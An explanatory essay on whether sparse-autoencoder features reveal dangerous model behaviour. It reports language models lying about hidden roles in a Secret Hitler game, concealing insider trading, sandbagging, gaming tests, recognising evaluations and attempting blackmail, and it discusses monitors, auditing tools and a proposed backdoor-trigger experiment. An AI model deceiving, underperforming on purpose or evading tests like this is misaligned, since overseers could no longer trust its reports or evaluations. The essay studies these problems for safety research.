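*The Secret Agenda*, by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), is the study people are most likely to cite for the claim that familiar features miss dangerous behaviour. The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. They gave each language model a transcript of five finished rounds and the role of Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. Other players then asked the model directly whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to play ruthlessly to win and that nobody enforced the rule against lying.

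All 38 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, lied at least once. Each model was run on between 2 and 30 trials. Grok 3 lied least often, in 2 of 10 trials.

To find out whether features would reveal the lies, the researchers searched the descriptions in Gemma Scope for words such as "deception" and "falsehood".

| Feature | Description | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
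| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The study doesn't give the number of transcripts that "mostly" and "reliably" refer to. An appendix also describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search or may contradict the main result. The researchers report a similar lack of activation on examples of a simulated stock trader concealing insider trading. Those examples came from an earlier study of GPT-4, so Gemma was processing a lie that another model had produced.

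They also tried to prevent lies by changing more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game with snails and slugs. Suppressing "tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop the model from falsely claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a banana feature did stop it from mentioning bananas, so suppression could work. However, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence, and strengthening a feature described as "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions.

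The descriptions may be too broad, as "animal" would be for a feature that responds only to dogs. A feature described as "falsehoods in political speech" could well have passages about lying politicians as its strongest examples. Someone who says "I am a Liberal" may be lying, but the sentence isn't about lying. "Deception" fits both a report of a lie and the lie itself, and a rater who sees only reports has no reason to notice the difference.

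The problem could also be in the features, in which case no change of wording would fix it. Perhaps none of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features responds to lying as such, or perhaps the model produces the lie through many features together.

Alternatively, the researchers' idea of deception may differ from the one the features reflect. DeLeeuw and colleagues counted every false claim about the model's team as deception. But bluffing is the point of this game, and many people wouldn't call a poker player dishonest for bluffing. If the deception features respond to betrayal and not to bluffing, they were correct not to activate, and "secrecy in interactions" describes the situation rather well.

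Faulty descriptions seem the most likely of these explanations, because they require nothing unusual about the model. A simple, helpful control would be to give the model the same transcript but make it a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. If feature 5665 is just as active, it responds to hidden roles or accusations, not to the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues list additional control conditions as future work.

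Their results therefore show that familiar descriptions can be poor guides to lying, which is a practical problem, but not that the lies depended on unfamiliar structure. Another of their experiments comes a little closer to showing that. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared its features when it traded and when it refused. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters in a plot, although nobody had selected features by their descriptions. However, the features that differed most had descriptions such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", so they may have tracked whether the model placed an order rather than whether it was dishonest.

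Someone using such features as a monitor risks false reassurance. Suppose that a deception feature activates on 10% of lies and 1% of honest statements, and that 20% of a model's statements are lies. When the feature is active, the probability of a lie rises to 71%, which is useful. When it is inactive, the probability falls only from 20% to 18.5%. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that failing to find a deception mechanism in a whole autoencoder doesn't show that the original model lacks it.

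### Where familiar concepts were enough

Other safety-relevant behaviour has turned out to depend on structure that people can easily name. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the later Othello study and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes one case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that direction seemed to stop the model from recognising evaluations, so the tests could again measure how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

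Any rater would recognise the concept of being tested, so the case shows that familiar structure can drive safety-relevant behaviour. In experiments with the Jacobian lens on the same model, removing words such as "fake" led to some blackmail attempts, which supports the same conclusion. But the researchers built the direction from a concept they already suspected was important, so the case is weaker evidence about whether a search for familiar features would have found it.

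Sparse autoencoders have occasionally helped with such a search. *AuditBench* includes models with a hidden bias against AI regulation. In one of them, the auditor identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's features about AI governance led the auditor to ask about policy. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example because the tool helped, but autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

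*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined models trained to underperform on purpose. In two of these models, the most active features included some described as hedging, refusal and programming errors, which appeared less often in the original model. These are plausible clues, but the researchers still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped the auditors.

Dangerous behaviour sometimes depends on familiar structure, and no experiment here shows it depending on structure that people would not recognise. The premise that it does is the least supported of the four. The evidence is also one-sided, because the cases researchers understood are the easiest to report.

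### Whether other checks would catch it

The most successful tools in *AuditBench* didn't use the target model's internals. An auditor that could only chat with the target identified its hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Success rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar methods reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

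These gains were uneven. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that outputs alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models in the earlier auditing game.

Reading a model's written reasoning is another check. In the Secret Agenda game, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it could lie because the system had no way to verify its answer. A monitor could catch that without a deception feature, but only if the model kept writing such reasoning down.

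Detectors trained directly on activations don't need descriptions either. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used activations to detect hidden deceptive behaviour of a kind that standard tests can miss. But somebody has to suspect the behaviour before training such a detector, if only to write the contrasting prompts. Other checks therefore work best against dangers people have already thought of. For dangers nobody has anticipated, much depends on whether the behaviour shows up in outputs before it does harm.

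### Reasons to prefer legible features anyway

People decide what counts as deception, sabotage or harm, but the internal cause of a behaviour needn't fit the concept that defines it. A safety researcher may therefore need to look for features that don't match the human concept of deception as well as ones that do. Banks, for example, define fraud in ordinary terms, yet the best sign of it may be an odd pattern in the timing of payments that no customer would call fraud.

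The experiments on J-space suggest a different defence. The model needed J-space to answer two-step questions, so a deliberate plot with several steps might also have to pass through concepts that have words. If so, tools that read words would detect the most worrying kind of misbehaviour. But the model could still write fluently without J-space. Harmful habits, such as flattering users or writing insecure code, may work more like fluent writing than planning, though the experiments did not test this.

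People often can't act on what they don't understand. Nanda gives the example of a model that inserts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The developer needs to know whether the model was confused or malicious, and can't tell from a feature that nobody can describe. Still, if a detector reliably predicts sabotage, the developer has good reason to pause the model and investigate before knowing the cause, even if the detector's most important feature looks like noise.

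Together, these points are a good reason to explain a problem in familiar terms once someone has found it, but a weaker reason to search only for familiar features.

### Scoring tools by the faults they help to find

Nanda proposes judging interpretability research by proxy tasks, objective tasks that researchers can do today and that resemble what they eventually want to do. His team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve measures of how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model in an interpretable way, and he says he learned little from it. Asking what autoencoders were useful for was more productive. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

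Auditing tasks score a tool by the auditor's success rate with it minus the success rate without it. No rater has to approve a feature, so even a feature that nobody can name can raise the score if it helps the auditor find the fault.

Task scores remove the human raters, but an auditor still has to interpret the output, so the auditor's concepts limit what the tool can contribute. For a model that secretly wrote code to pass specific tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general coding questions and missed the behaviour. If a relevant and clearly described feature can fail to help the auditor, an unfamiliar one probably will too.

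Someone also has to choose which faults to test for. The 14 "concerning" behaviours in *AuditBench* include scepticism about AI regulation, withholding information from users who might harm animals, and flattering users in a "sensible and appropriate" way. Most people would probably object to a model that hid any strong bias, but they would disagree about how much each of these behaviours matters, and some would rather test for a hidden bias in favour of regulation.

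Such choices can change which tool ranks first. The table compares ordinary chat against access to records from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tested the model in many conversations.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | With Petri's records |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
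| Both, weighted equally | 60% | 61% |

Someone who cares mainly about deference to users would choose Petri, and someone who cares mainly about the animal-welfare behaviour would choose ordinary chat. With equal weights, the two are practically tied. Publishing the results for each behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights, but it doesn't help with behaviours that nobody listed. The original model had faults of its own, and an auditor who reported only one of those would get no credit, however serious it was.

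Task scores also depend on how researchers planted the fault. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Attempts using the oracles identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, compared with 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating those models' outputs. Both groups showed the quirk about equally often. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores tools in a similar way, notes that success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

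A task score is better evidence of usefulness for safety than raters' approval of a feature's top examples, because an auditor's answers can be checked and found wrong. Task scoring also makes the choice of concepts more visible, since anyone can dispute the list of faults used in the task.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare what a tool tuned for human agreement and a matched untuned tool reveal about dangerous behaviour. In the closest study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each one for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score was how often a judge model correctly predicted, from a feature's description, which passages activate that feature. The steering score measured whether strengthening a feature made the language model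 write fluently about the described concept while still following instructions.

The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.30. Leaving ties aside, this means that if you pick two autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. Interpretability had almost no relation to how much this selection improved steering.

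Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a poor guide to usefulness for steering. None of the autoencoders was tuned for human agreement, so their results don't show that selecting for it loses unfamiliar structure. The steering score also rewards a feature for producing the concept in its description, so a feature without a recognisable concept could hardly score well on either interpretability or steering.

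A direct test could start with models that each insert a security flaw into code in response to some trigger. Half would have a familiar trigger, such as any mention of cooking. For the other half, researchers could take a feature that raters had called meaningless and use the texts that activate it as the trigger. Raters would try to name each trigger from examples to confirm which ones are unfamiliar.

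For each model, the researchers would train two autoencoders on the same data, with the same number of features, the same sparsity and similar rebuilding error. One would get an extra reward when a judge model, checked against human raters, can predict its features from their descriptions. Auditors who don't know which autoencoder they have would then look for the trigger. The number to watch is

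extra loss = (U − U′) − (F − F′)

where U and F are the auditors' success rates on unfamiliar and familiar triggers with the ordinary autoencoder, and U′ and F′ are the rates with the tuned one. If tuning raises success on familiar triggers from 60% to 65% but lowers it on unfamiliar ones from 50% to 30%, the extra loss is 20 + 5 = 25 percentage points. An extra loss near zero, measured precisely, would count against the worry.

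The auditors might fail on unfamiliar triggers with both autoencoders because they can't interpret what they see. Researchers should therefore also train detectors on the raw activations, on all the features of each autoencoder, and on only the features that raters approve. If the detectors succeed with the raw activations and all the features but fail with the approved ones, selecting features by approval removed the information. If they fail only with the tuned autoencoder's features, the information was lost in tuning.

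The results of Szablewski and colleagues are a reason to plant the triggers with several training methods, since a single method could make either autoencoder look better than it is. A large extra loss would apply only to triggers that researchers had deliberately made unfamiliar. It would not show whether models develop dangerous behaviour of this kind in ordinary training, and an auditor who relies on recognisable features would struggle to find out.
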